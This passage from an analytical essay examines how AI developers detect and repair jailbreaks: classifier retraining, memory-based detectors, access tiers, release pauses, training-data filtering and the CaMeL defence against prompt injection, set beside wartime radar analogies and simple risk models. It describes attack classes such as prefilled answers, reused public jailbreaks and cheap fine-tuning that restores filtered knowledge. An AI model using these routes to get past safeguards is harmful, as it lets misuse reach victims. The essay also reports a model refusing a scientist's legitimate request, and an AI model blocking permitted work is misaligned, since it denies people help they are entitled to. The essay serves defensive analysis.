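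RAND's claim therefore holds up well for a single prompt and fairly well for a technique. It is much less certain for a class, which RAND's experiment didn't test.

### Repair from a single example

Researchers have tried to use one observed jailbreak to protect against similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly rather than look for a perfect defence. They tested this with six attack strategies on three models that are now old (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models), using a separate classifier to screen the requests.

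The defender saw as little as one successful example of each strategy. It gave the example to another language model, which summarised the trick and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers call this step "proliferation". The defender then retrained the classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless requests, and adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate the same.

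Training the classifier on one observed example per strategy, along with imitations of it, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. Against variants that the classifier hadn't seen, the reduction was 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of attack, 12% succeeded when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations.

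Peng and colleagues also tried four other defences. One had a language model write text-matching rules, which is close to what a developer might do in a hurry. The rules worked very well on attacks like the examples, but their effectiveness fell much more on the variants than the retrained classifier's did.

The 93.6% is encouraging, but the test covered only variants of the six strategies the defender had already seen, such as a longer version of the same attack or the same trick with an extra layer of encoding. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the repaired classifier for whatever it still let through. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may design attacks around it.

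They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it couldn't stop the answer in time. Their method starts only once someone has noticed the attack. They warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer can cause great damage, because the repair comes only after the first successful attack.

### Defences that remember attacks

More recent designs try to avoid retraining altogether. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that stores the model's activations for past attacks and past harmless requests. For each new request, the system finds the most similar examples of each kind and checks which group is closer. One AI agent then drafts a response, another reviews it, and the system adds the result to its memory. Detection accuracy is 98% in the paper's abstract but averages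 85% across five models and six attacks in its introduction, so it is unclear how well the method works.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that stores written rules instead. The system scores each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or higher, it writes a rule describing the request's disguise rather than its subject, so a rule learned from a request about explosives can also stop one about malware. The memory starts empty, and the first successful attacks count against the system in the evaluation. Hu and Hooi report that attack success fell substantially across four families of jailbreak, that the defence still worked when they combined several disguises to evade the rules, and that it didn't refuse more harmless requests as the memory grew.

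The system first labels each request with a type of disguise, or as harmless if it detects none, and it never writes a rule after a request it has labelled harmless. A jailbreak that looks entirely ordinary can therefore succeed any number of times without prompting a new rule. Amazon's researchers had used a request of roughly that kind.

A third approach needs no examples of jailbreaks at all. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) strengthens or weakens a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word influences the next. The researchers trained it on different sets of harmful requests and compared the results:

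| Harmful requests used in training | Attacks rejected | Rate of refusals in an over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, with no jailbreak | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Machine-optimised jailbreaks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests did almost as well as training on all three. This suggests that the defence mostly learned to recognise the harmful request underneath the disguise. If so, the developer wouldn't have to see each new disguise before the defence could block it. If the result holds for stronger models and for attackers who search for weaknesses, it would matter more than faster retraining. But a defence that lets through about 4% of attacks still needs repair, and refusing 10% of the harmless requests in such a test is a serious drawback for a commercial service.

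### DeepSeek, Kimi and Grok

Some developers haven't made even the easy repairs. A jailbreak shared on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI's testers took about 15 minutes to reuse it, and it succeeded on every harmful request in the test. The model refused all of the same requests when the testers made them directly, so it would have received a perfect score on ordinary safety checks.

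V4-Pro is an open-weight model, and *Security Stress Test* stresses that developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. That doesn't fully explain the failure, because the testers reached the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. DeepSeek could also have trained the new model against the jailbreak, which was already public. Detecting the attack was not the difficulty, and blocking that one prompt would have been about as trivial as RAND's researchers supposed.

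Moonshot, another Chinese developer, did prepare for misuse of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability ahead of publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, had already found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits.

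Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under a known class of attack in which the user supplies the opening of the model's answer. Six months earlier, FAR.AI had used an attack of this class on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 99.6% success. A company can refuse to accept user-supplied openings when it runs a model on its own servers, but not when someone else runs a downloaded copy, so the model itself has to be made resistant before release.

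The developer of an open-weight model usually has to wait until the next model to repair a weakness. Even then, the repair protects only the people who switch, and someone who wants to exploit the weakness can keep the old version.

Grok 4.5 is a case of partial repair. Timm and colleagues' expert-assembled attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5. The automatic grader was unreliable on biology, but if it made similar errors on both versions, those errors can't easily explain the fall from ten to zero. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall.

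A filter that recognises dangerous biology would produce this pattern, because it would stop a jailbreak from yielding answers about pathogens but not about explosives or cyberattacks. Hu and Hooi's rules instead block the jailbreak technique whatever the subject. Protecting biology first may be sensible, given how much harm a biological weapon could do, but the jailbreaks still worked on other subjects.

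### How developers try to shorten the cycle

After the suspension, Anthropic opened its new reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and in June it announced that a team would watch its main channels for such reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to attack a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also agreed to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

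Before the launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. Its own staff and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. The company also began requiring Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks afterwards, a condition that it said hurt its relations with customers.

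Automated testing can find some weaknesses before attackers do. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI models checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted. A check like this speeds up repairs because engineers don't have to investigate false alarms from the testing.

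Such testing doesn't always need rare expertise. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, experts found most of their extra jailbreaks in the domains where random search had also succeeded. Across the ten combinations of model and domain, the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use random tests to learn which domains need work, then train on the successful attacks. Peng's proliferation method could produce variants of each attack for this training.

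### The slowest step

When someone reports a jailbreak to a developer willing to fix it, the slowest step is probably deciding what to do. Anthropic understood Amazon's technique almost at once and had a classifier for it within 18 days, but it also had to agree with the government on how serious the problem was and what would count as a fix. DeepSeek's failure to block a public jailbreak also seems to reflect its priorities, since the engineering was easy. A common severity scale could help by leaving the parties less to argue about each time.

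A developer may not notice an unreported jailbreak for months, and none of the research on rapid repair measures that delay. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would detect the jailbreak, and a round-the-clock team that watches for reports can't respond without one. Anthropic's stored conversations help only while it keeps them. If someone used a bypass steadily for three months before Anthropic noticed, about two-thirds of the conversations would be past the 30-day retention period, unless the company had already flagged them and kept them longer.

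## Changing the terms of the contest

Jailbreakers can start probing a repaired classifier the day it is deployed. In electronic warfare, a few moves gained more time than a repair does, because they made the opponent's existing equipment useless and forced him to build something new. AI developers have begun to make comparable moves. Some control who gets a model, and others change what the model knows or what outside text can make it do.

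### Centimetric radar

In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham built a cavity magnetron, a copper device that produced powerful radio waves only about 10 cm long. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 cm, a 70 cm dish gives a beam of about 8 degrees. The RAF's older anti-submarine radar used waves of about 1.7 metres, so an equally narrow beam would have required an antenna 12 metres wide, which no patrol aircraft could carry.

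The new wavelength was also outside the range of the Metox receivers that U-boats had carried since the autumn of 1942. Early warning receivers covered one radar or a small set of them, as Goebel notes, and could not detect a radar on a new band. From about March 1943, an aircraft with centimetric radar could reach a surfaced U-boat at night without warning. Germany lost about 40 U-boats in May and pulled most of the others out of the North Atlantic. Codebreaking, more escort ships and longer-range aircraft also contributed to this defeat.

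German engineers recovered a radar set with the same kind of magnetron in early February, before the worst losses, when a British bomber carrying H2S crashed near Rotterdam. But U-boats did not get Naxos, a receiver for the new band, until the autumn. In the meantime, a captured British airman told his interrogators that aircraft were homing on faint emissions from Metox, and the German navy ordered crews to switch it off.

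The surprise therefore lasted six to eight months. The narrower beam was a permanent gain because it came from the wavelength itself and did not depend on surprise. In 1944 the U-boats also changed the terms of the contest by adopting the schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesel engines under water, so radar had to detect the top of a tube instead of a hull.

### Missiles that home on radar

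An ordinary radar must transmit to detect anything, and a missile with a receiver in its nose can follow the pulses back to the antenna. The first such missile in wide use was the Shrike, which the United States fired in Vietnam. Ground crews had to fit it with a seeker for a particular kind of radar before take-off. Its successor, HARM, has a single seeker that covers a wide range of radars.

The simplest defence is to switch the radar off. A missile fired from 40 km away at twice the speed of sound takes about a minute to arrive, so a crew that transmits for 20 seconds will be silent well before then. (Later missiles can store the location of the signal's source, which is one reason crews also move.) But a crew that transmits for 20 seconds in every ten minutes is blind 97% of the time, so the missile achieves most of what a jammer would, even if it never hits the radar.

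Yugoslavia's air-defence crews fought this way in 1999. NATO fired hundreds of anti-radar missiles at them, and most of their mobile batteries survived the war, but they shot down only two piloted aircraft in eleven weeks. Decoy transmitters and sensors that don't transmit, such as infrared cameras, have made anti-radar missiles less effective since the 1960s, but no crew that depends on radar can ignore them.

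### Stealth

Stealth reduces the echo itself. The American F-117, the first operational aircraft designed for stealth from the start, had flat panels that reflected pulses away from the radar and a coating that absorbed much of the rest. Without jamming, a radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section. Cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000 therefore cuts the range to a tenth, say from 200 km to 20 km, and the area that one radar can watch to a hundredth. The detecting side would need a transmitter 10,000 times as powerful to recover the lost range by power alone.

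The F-117 entered service in 1983 and flew through the 1991 Gulf War without a loss. On 27 March 1999, a Yugoslav battery with missiles of a 1960s design shot one down near Belgrade. The crew used a search radar with a wavelength of a metre or more. Waves that long are comparable in size to parts of the aircraft, so its angled panels do much less to hide it. Goebel points out that such radars detect stealth aircraft better but aren't precise enough to aim a missile. The battery still needed its targeting radar, which it switched on briefly when the aircraft was close. American aircraft had also been flying predictable routes.

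The advantage had lasted 16 years, and a single loss didn't end it. The United States built more stealth aircraft, and designers of ordinary combat aircraft adopted some stealth features to help their jammers. Stealth also had drawbacks. The F-117 carried no radar because the transmissions could have revealed its position, and designers can't easily make an aircraft stealthy from every direction.

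### Drones on optical fibre

Drone pilots in Ukraine can change radio frequencies quickly, but some have stopped using radio altogether. From 2024, first Russian and then Ukrainian units flew small attack drones that unwound a spool of optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The video also stays clear near the ground, where hills and buildings block radio.

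The fibre makes the drone worse in other respects. Ten kilometres of it weighs roughly a kilogram with the spool, so the drone has to carry a smaller battery or explosive charge. The line can snag or break, sharp turns are risky, and fibre left on the ground may lead the enemy back to the pilot.

Russia had this method largely to itself for less than a year before Ukraine copied it. Drones on both sides still have the advantage over radio jammers, whose designers can't do much about the fibre, so defenders have turned to physical obstacles and weapons. They hang nets over roads, shoot at drones with shotguns and automatic turrets, and ram them with interceptor drones, which they may guide with small radars. Nets are cheap, and these defences also work against radio-controlled drones because they don't depend on how the pilot steers.

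### Restricting the strongest version

An AI developer can avoid part of the contest by deciding who may use a model instead of judging every request by its words. Anthropic did this when it limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public.

Both companies best known for strong safeguards now have several levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers for recent Claude models since October 2026, up from one, according to its help page. Customers on the free plan can't apply. Life scientists can also apply for access to the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and the defensive work they plan to do, and approval isn't automatic, according to the scheme's help page. IT Brief New Zealand reports that verified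 users get fewer refusals on approved tasks, while safeguards against requests that could cause real harm stay on. In biology, OpenAI offers a specialised model to vetted developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

A separate tier for verified users helps with the hardest cases for a classifier, in which a criminal and a security engineer send the same words. The engineer can prove who she is and move to that tier. The developer can then keep the public filter strict while refusing fewer legitimate requests, and a request for a working exploit on the public model becomes somewhat more suspicious because fewer honest people need to make it there.

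The checks are themselves a target. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post, compares them to the rules that make banks verify their customers. Some criminals get bank accounts despite those rules. Anthropic has announced that it is adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access. If 150 organisations each had 20 users with access, and each account had a one in a thousand chance of being stolen in a year, the developer should expect three stolen accounts a year and would have a 95% chance of at least one. OpenAI requires individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on extra account security, which directly addresses the risk of stolen accounts.

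Identity checks also apply to people outside these programmes. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic asks Claude users for a physical government document in a few cases that it hasn't specified. That makes banned accounts harder to replace, which is a problem for an automated jailbreak search that triggers thousands of blocks. Some honest users also have to give the company an identity document such as a passport.

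A more basic weakness of tiering is that Fable 5 still has most of Mythos 5's abilities behind its filters. If someone found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity filters, vetting Mythos users would no longer protect much. Restricting access works best when the public model lacks the dangerous ability, but then the public also loses whatever good that ability could do.

Outsiders may eventually be able to rebuild a restricted system. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI agents can reproduce specialised biology tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding a tool offers less protection, and developers would also have to be careful about what they publish.

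### Holding back a release

Outsiders can't jailbreak a model that its developer hasn't released. Anthropic's pause on general releases is meant to last until the company has improved its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

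*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company's separate pause on releases has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers are good enough, which makes it more relevant to jailbreaks than the training delay.

A pause gives engineers time without giving jailbreakers a target. Like the British delay over Window, it helps only if the company uses the time to build the defence. Hired testers can attack a new classifier in private, but it is hard to learn how often the classifier blocks harmless work without requests from ordinary customers. Anthropic could get some of that information by running the new classifier silently on requests to its older models.

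The main limit on holding back a model is that other developers continue to improve theirs. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company holds back a model for longer than the 2026 gap, attackers may be able to get a comparable one elsewhere, with weaker safeguards or none.

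Lifland (2026) makes a similar objection about a different danger in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A better jailbreak filter shouldn't take many years to build, so a pause of a few months by one company could be long enough, provided its competitors don't release something equally dangerous in the meantime.

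### Removing knowledge from training data

A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training text before training begins. Researchers call this pretraining data filtering.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin over random guessing shrank by a third, and they kept their useful abilities. For example, if guessing gave 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, a filtered one would score 45%. Filtering therefore reduced the models' harmful knowledge but left much of it in place.

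The method looked especially promising for open-weight models, because anyone can remove a classifier from a downloaded copy or train away its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a subject out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They then trained the models further on that subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps. Casper said in a statement released by the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

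That claim was too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that a single run of those 10,000 steps takes about ten hours on a modern AI chip and costs roughly $50. The attacker also needs the skill to do it and a suitable set of documents, and either could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

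Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers use these models to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left various sets of viral proteins out of the training data. The broadest filter removed every known viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

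Filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins, and it worked better on larger models. Ordinary models get better at predicting mutations as they grow. A model trained without viral proteins got 99% of that improvement on other proteins but only about 36% on viral ones, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, which the unfiltered models handled best, and predictions for the influenza family hardly changed.

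The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins, which restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the filter as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the model, roughly in proportion between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost around $5,000 to $8,000. This is a crude extrapolation from one family of models, but it suggests size alone won't stop a well-funded group. A cheaper attack may also exist, since the team tested only one kind of fine-tuning. Scale, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that some filtered knowledge may remain in biology models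 and that common techniques can recover it.

The experiment suggests that controlling data can help. A model trained without one family of viruses learned little about it from the others, so an attacker needs the missing sequences. Protein sequences are mostly public, but unpublished laboratory methods might be out of reach, and obtaining them would then be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing.

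Filtering should last much longer in a closed model, because outsiders can't freely retrain it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A capable model that can look things up and reason about them will probably lose less from filtering than a small one that relies on memory.

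### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. Agents are vulnerable to a different attack, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. The user is the victim, so a filter that looks for harmful requests from users may not help.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who suggested in 2023 that one model should plan the work and another should read the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to a new client, whose address is in the inbox. CaMeL handles the request like this:

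1. A planning model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the client's message, extract the address, fetch the minutes, send them.
2. A second model reads the message and returns an email address. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before anything leaves the system, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. If the rules don't allow the minutes to go to an address that came from an unverified email, it stops or asks the user.

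If the message contains an order to forward all the user's passwords, nothing happens, because the program has no step for that and the message can't add one. An attacker could still supply a false address, which would change the data without changing the program's steps, so the design needs the labels as well as the separation between the two models.

Unlike a classifier, CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it, so an attacker gains nothing against the planner by rewording the attack, however many times they try. A fibre-optic drone is similarly protected from jamming because it has no radio receiver.

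The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, and it depends on how good the security rules are. An injected message can still make the second model write a false summary, which may mislead the user without triggering any forbidden action. Some information can also leak indirectly, for example through the number of times a program repeats a step. If the system asks for approval too often, people will start approving requests without reading them.

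On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. It performed worst on tasks where the agent had to read something before it could plan its actions. A request such as "do whatever the email from my boss says" is hard to support because the user wants untrusted text to determine the actions.

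*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) later applied the idea to a harder setting, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and found the same difficulty. The planner writes out every branch it might need before it sees anything on the screen. This design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on a standard benchmark, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into a branch the planner had written for another situation.

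CaMeL offers no defense against a user who attempts a jailbreak, because its planner is designed to trust the user's request. Nobody has found an equivalent separation for chatbots, because the model has to answer the same text that might be dangerous.

### What open weights give up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't patch downloaded copies, ban their users' accounts, or review their conversations. The University of Oxford noted that governments can't recall those copies either. Users can also remove classifiers, so the remaining safeguards are refusal training and data filtering, and fine-tuning can undo both cheaply. FAR.AI's results on DeepSeek and Kimi suggest that attackers often don't even need to fine-tune the model.

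There is a strong case for open release. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on making open models safer, credits them with transparency, open research and decentralised access. Researchers can look inside them, and no company can change or withdraw them overnight. In June 2026, one government order made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, including to customers outside the United States. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model this way, which helps a hospital that relies on one but also lets a criminal keep using it.

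They also help people whose work resembles what the filters block. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test by a researcher who wanted a report on a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded the other models' answers. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored up to 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question graded by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal did hinder a scientist's work, and strict filters give such people a reason to switch models.

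So far, the main protection against misuse of open models has been that they are less capable. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cybersecurity. A lag of four to seven months also gives defenders some time to use the stronger models to find and fix software flaws before everyone has a similar tool. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes an attempt to use that time, with $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software.

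Closed developers also try to stop others from copying their models to catch up. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model on certain topics, including distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Holding a model back could also slow open developers if much of their speed comes from distillation, but it won't if they mostly do their own research.

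Open weights mainly undermine safeguards that restrict the user. CaMeL, by contrast, protects an agent from injected instructions. The person running the agent wants that protection and has no reason to remove it, so the design works as well around an open model as around a closed one.

### How long each advantage may last

| Move | Record so far | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetric radar | Six to eight months of surprise, and a permanently sharper beam | A receiver for the new band |
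| Anti-radar missiles | In use since the 1960s | Short transmissions, decoys, or sensors that don't transmit |
| Stealth | 16 years before the first combat loss | Long-wave radar and a way to aim at short range |
| Fibre-optic drones | Beyond the reach of radio jamming since 2024 | Nets, guns or interceptors |
| Restricted access | Months | A stolen account, a jailbreak of the public version, or a comparable open model |
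| Delayed release | Lasts as long as the developer waits | A comparable model from someone else |
| Data filtering | Probably durable in a closed model; under $100 to undo in the open ones tested | The missing data and some fine-tuning |
| CaMeL | Injected text can't add steps to the plan | Badly written rules, careless approval, or a task that can't be planned in advance |

CaMeL looks the most durable of the AI moves, although it addresses the narrowest problem and leaves users with fewer completed tasks. Filtering a closed model's training data looks second, but this is less certain because nobody knows how much a very capable model can work out from the remaining data.

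Restricted access and delay are more like the secrecy of the 10 cm band. They work at once and need no breakthrough, but they depend on others lacking the technology. By AISI's figures for cybersecurity, that may hold for only four to seven months after a leading model comes out. This is less time than the Germans took to get Naxos into their U-boats after the crash near Rotterdam.

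## When fast repair is enough and when it is not

A developer can limit the harm from jailbreaks by fixing each one sooner or by making the next one harder to find. The two approaches are equally good if harm depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working, but making jailbreaks harder to find is better if a single success can do all the damage.

### Breaks and exposed days

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. After each repair, attackers take $T$ days on average to find a new bypass, which then stays open for $D$ days. A full cycle lasts $T + D$ days, so in a year

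$$\text{breaks} = \frac{365}{T+D} \qquad \text{exposed days} = \frac{365\,D}{T+D}$$

| | $T$ | $D$ | Breaks a year | Exposed days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 24 | 122 |
| Repairs take half as long | 10 | 2.5 | 29 | 73 |
| Bypasses take twice as long to find | 20 | 5 | 15 | 73 |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of $T$ to $D$, so halving one has the same effect as doubling the other. But faster repair slightly increases the number of breaks, because attackers start their next search sooner. With instant repair, there would still be about 37 breaks a year.

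Software flaws give a rough idea of how long repairs take. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) includes 59 flaws whose first recorded patch came after the first record of exploitation. The median gap was 7.6 days, and 49 of the 59 had a patch within 30 days. The true gaps could be longer or shorter, because most of the exploitation records are catalogue listings, which may come after exploitation began, and the first recorded patch may not be the first one written.

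A patch also has to reach users. *Aftershock* (2026), a paper on Linux flaws that Android inherits, reports a median delay of at least 71 days between the original fix and the downstream one. A developer that hosts its own model avoids this delay.

### Losses an air force could absorb

For an air force, exposure was usually the better measure. RAF Bomber Command flew 297,663 night sorties in the Second World War and lost 7,449 aircraft on them, a loss rate of 2.5%, according to *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45*. At that rate, more than half of all crews would fail to complete a tour of 30 operations, but the force could continue as long as Britain replaced the men and aircraft. Each extra month that a jammer worked saved roughly another month's worth of aircraft.

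London's defence against the V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless aircraft, also improved enough to matter, though it was never complete. On the first night of mass attacks, in June 1944, the Germans launched 244. Group Captain John Alexander writes in an RAF journal that the defences brought down 33 and that 70 landed on London. On 28 August, the defences shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England.

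Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) pointed out in *The Absolute Weapon* that Londoners would not have considered that record good if the other four had carried atomic bombs. A defence against atomic weapons must be far more reliable. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 atomic missiles, it would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.9%.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, explained why the older standard no longer applied. Conventional bombing did its damage gradually over a long campaign, which gave the defender time to fight back. The atomic bomb could do the same damage in a day. He concluded that the main aim of armed forces should now be to avert wars by guaranteeing retaliation, rather than to win them.

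Some misuse of AI resembles conventional bombing. If a jailbreak helps criminals write fraudulent emails, twice as many exposed days probably means about twice as much fraud. Help with a biological weapon is closer to Brodie's case. Suppose each break had a one in a thousand chance of leading to a catastrophe, however quickly the developer repaired it. The yearly risk in the model would then be 2.4% at the starting point, 2.9% with faster repairs and 1.5% with a longer search for each bypass.

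### How long an attacker needs

Turning a dangerous answer into a weapon may take long enough for a repair to matter. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) studied this delay in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Theirs covers novices with less than $30,000. They assume these novices have no chance of causing large-scale harm unless they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

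In this model, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. A project that needs 100 answers from the AI and gets ten a day takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, it takes 40, and some people will give up. Experts estimate how many would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

Clymer and colleagues then simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. Risk started to rise quickly, but in their example it took three months to pass the limit because novices still had to do the work. A developer that needed one month to respond could therefore keep the risk acceptable, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, which took at most 18 days, would have been fast enough.

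But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, not when the developer learns of it. If the response takes a month, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. The example assumes the developer works hard at this, including by testing continuously, offering a bounty, and buying jailbreaks on the black market once a novice could afford them.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. One questionable assumption is that a public jailbreak doesn't cause more people to make an attempt. They also accept that a one-month response would be too slow if someone could do large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave that case unsolved. A skilled group that needed the AI for only one missing step might be that fast.

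To include this delay in the invented model, suppose an attacker needs the same bypass for two weeks without interruption, and the time each bypass stays open varies at random around its average (an exponential distribution). At the starting point, about 1.5 bypasses a year would last that long. Making bypasses twice as hard to find would reduce this to 0.9 a year, while halving the average repair time would reduce it to 0.1. Faster repair therefore helps far more than making bypasses harder to find, the reverse of the result for a catastrophe that needs only one answer.

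An attacker who can save his work and resume with the next bypass weakens that protection. To collect two weeks of access, he would need about six weeks at the starting point and ten weeks after either improvement. Speed and durability again help equally, though he also has to obtain each new bypass.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one search at a time, and every repair leaves the next search just as hard as the last. Changing these assumptions gives quite different results:

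| Change to the starting point | Breaks in the first year | Exposed days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 122 |
| Ten people search independently | 61 | 304 |
| Half of repairs miss a variant that takes one day to find | 35 | 174 |
| Each repair makes the next search 10% longer | 14 | 70 |
| AI halves both search and repair times | 49 | 122 |

With ten people searching, one of them finds a bypass after about a day. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time each person needs to find a bypass reduces exposure only from 304 days to 261. These figures also rest on the assumption that everyone stops searching while a bypass is open. Under that assumption, faster repair increases the number of breaks. If people keep searching, several bypasses can be open at once, and faster repair doesn't change the number of breaks.

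More layers of defence can offset large numbers of attackers, as Lohn (2025) calculated for cyberattacks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. If each of $n$ independent layers fails with probability $p$, an attempt gets through all of them with probability $p^n$. Ten layers that each fail half the time let through about one attempt in a thousand, and twenty let through about one in a million. Going from ten layers to twenty therefore offsets a roughly thousandfold increase in attempts.

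Attackers who learn are harder to stop because they can beat the layers one at a time, so the defender has to catch them while they try. In Lohn's example, each of 15 layers takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is below 5%. With only three such layers, which is closer to what a chatbot has, about one attacker in 19 would get through. Three layers would protect about as well as the 15 if each took about 100 attempts to break.

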